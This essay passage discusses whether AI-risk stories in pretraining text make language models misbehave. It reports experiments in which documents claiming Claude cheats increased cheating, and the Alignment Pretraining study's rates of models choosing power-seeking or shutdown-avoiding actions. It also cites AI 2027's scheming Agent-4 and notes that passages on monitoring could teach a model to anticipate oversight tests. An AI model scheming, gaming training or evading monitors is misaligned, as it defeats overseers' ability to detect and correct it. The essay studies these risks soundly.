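Language models also learn from scenarios, because developers train them on text from the internet. If most of that text shows AIs lying and seizing power, a model asked to act as an AI might do the same. Experiments have made this plausible. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one that always answered in German. Some of the models then answered in German when playing that chatbot, although they had seen no examples of its conversations. In 2025 Anthropic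 researchers trained models on documents claiming that its Claude models tend to cheat on their training tasks. The models became more inclined to cheat, though ordinary safety training removed the most severe cheating.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of what such text does during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained four versions of a small, 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on text from which they had removed almost everything about AI, along with stories about hostile non-human minds. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents showed AIs misbehaving in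 risky situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 short situations with two possible actions, one acceptable and one that would help an AI gain power or avoid shutdown. An AI wrote these questions from well-known safety texts. In one, based on the passage of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 plans Agent-5, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The artificial documents covered the situations in the questions based on articles, but not the situations in the questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

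| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to situations the documents had never covered. The bad examples had a much smaller effect, adding six points on the article questions and nothing on the others. The ordinary model already scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and the extra bad examples moved it closer. These results are poor evidence that stories about scheming AIs cause AIs to scheme.

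Removing AI discussion improved results by 14 to 18 points, but the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, much of it unrelated to catastrophe, so removing catastrophe stories can't be credited with the whole improvement.

Tice and colleagues then put every version through the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With a prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with good examples. The version with bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model that has seen clear cases of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

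These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, with one training run per version. Tice and colleagues say that the models are well behind the frontier and that the questions measure tendencies, not what a model would do with real tools. The result for good examples seems solid within those limits, but the result for bad examples is too weak and inconsistent to justify asking anyone to stop writing scenarios.

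The extra documents in pretraining came to about 5 billion tokens. A scenario of 30,000 words is about 40,000 tokens, so matching them would take 125,000 copies. No single story matters much at that scale, though thousands of retellings, summaries and arguments about it might.

Developers are also better placed than writers to deal with the problem. They choose the training text, and Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples in the last tenth of pretraining or later, though this lowered scores on standard tests of ability by two to four percentage points. Writers can still help by showing an AI that considers a harmful action and gives reasons for rejecting it. The useful documents often did this, but AI risk scenarios rarely do. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 schemes and its replacements are mostly obedient, and no scene shows an AI that could seize power explaining why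 it won't.

Tice and colleagues would still filter some material, such as detailed discussion of how overseers monitor a model's reasoning. *AI 2027* describes the tests that expose Agent-4, and a model trained on the scenario could learn to expect them. Developers therefore have a better reason to remove those passages from the training data than to remove the plot about a villainous AI.
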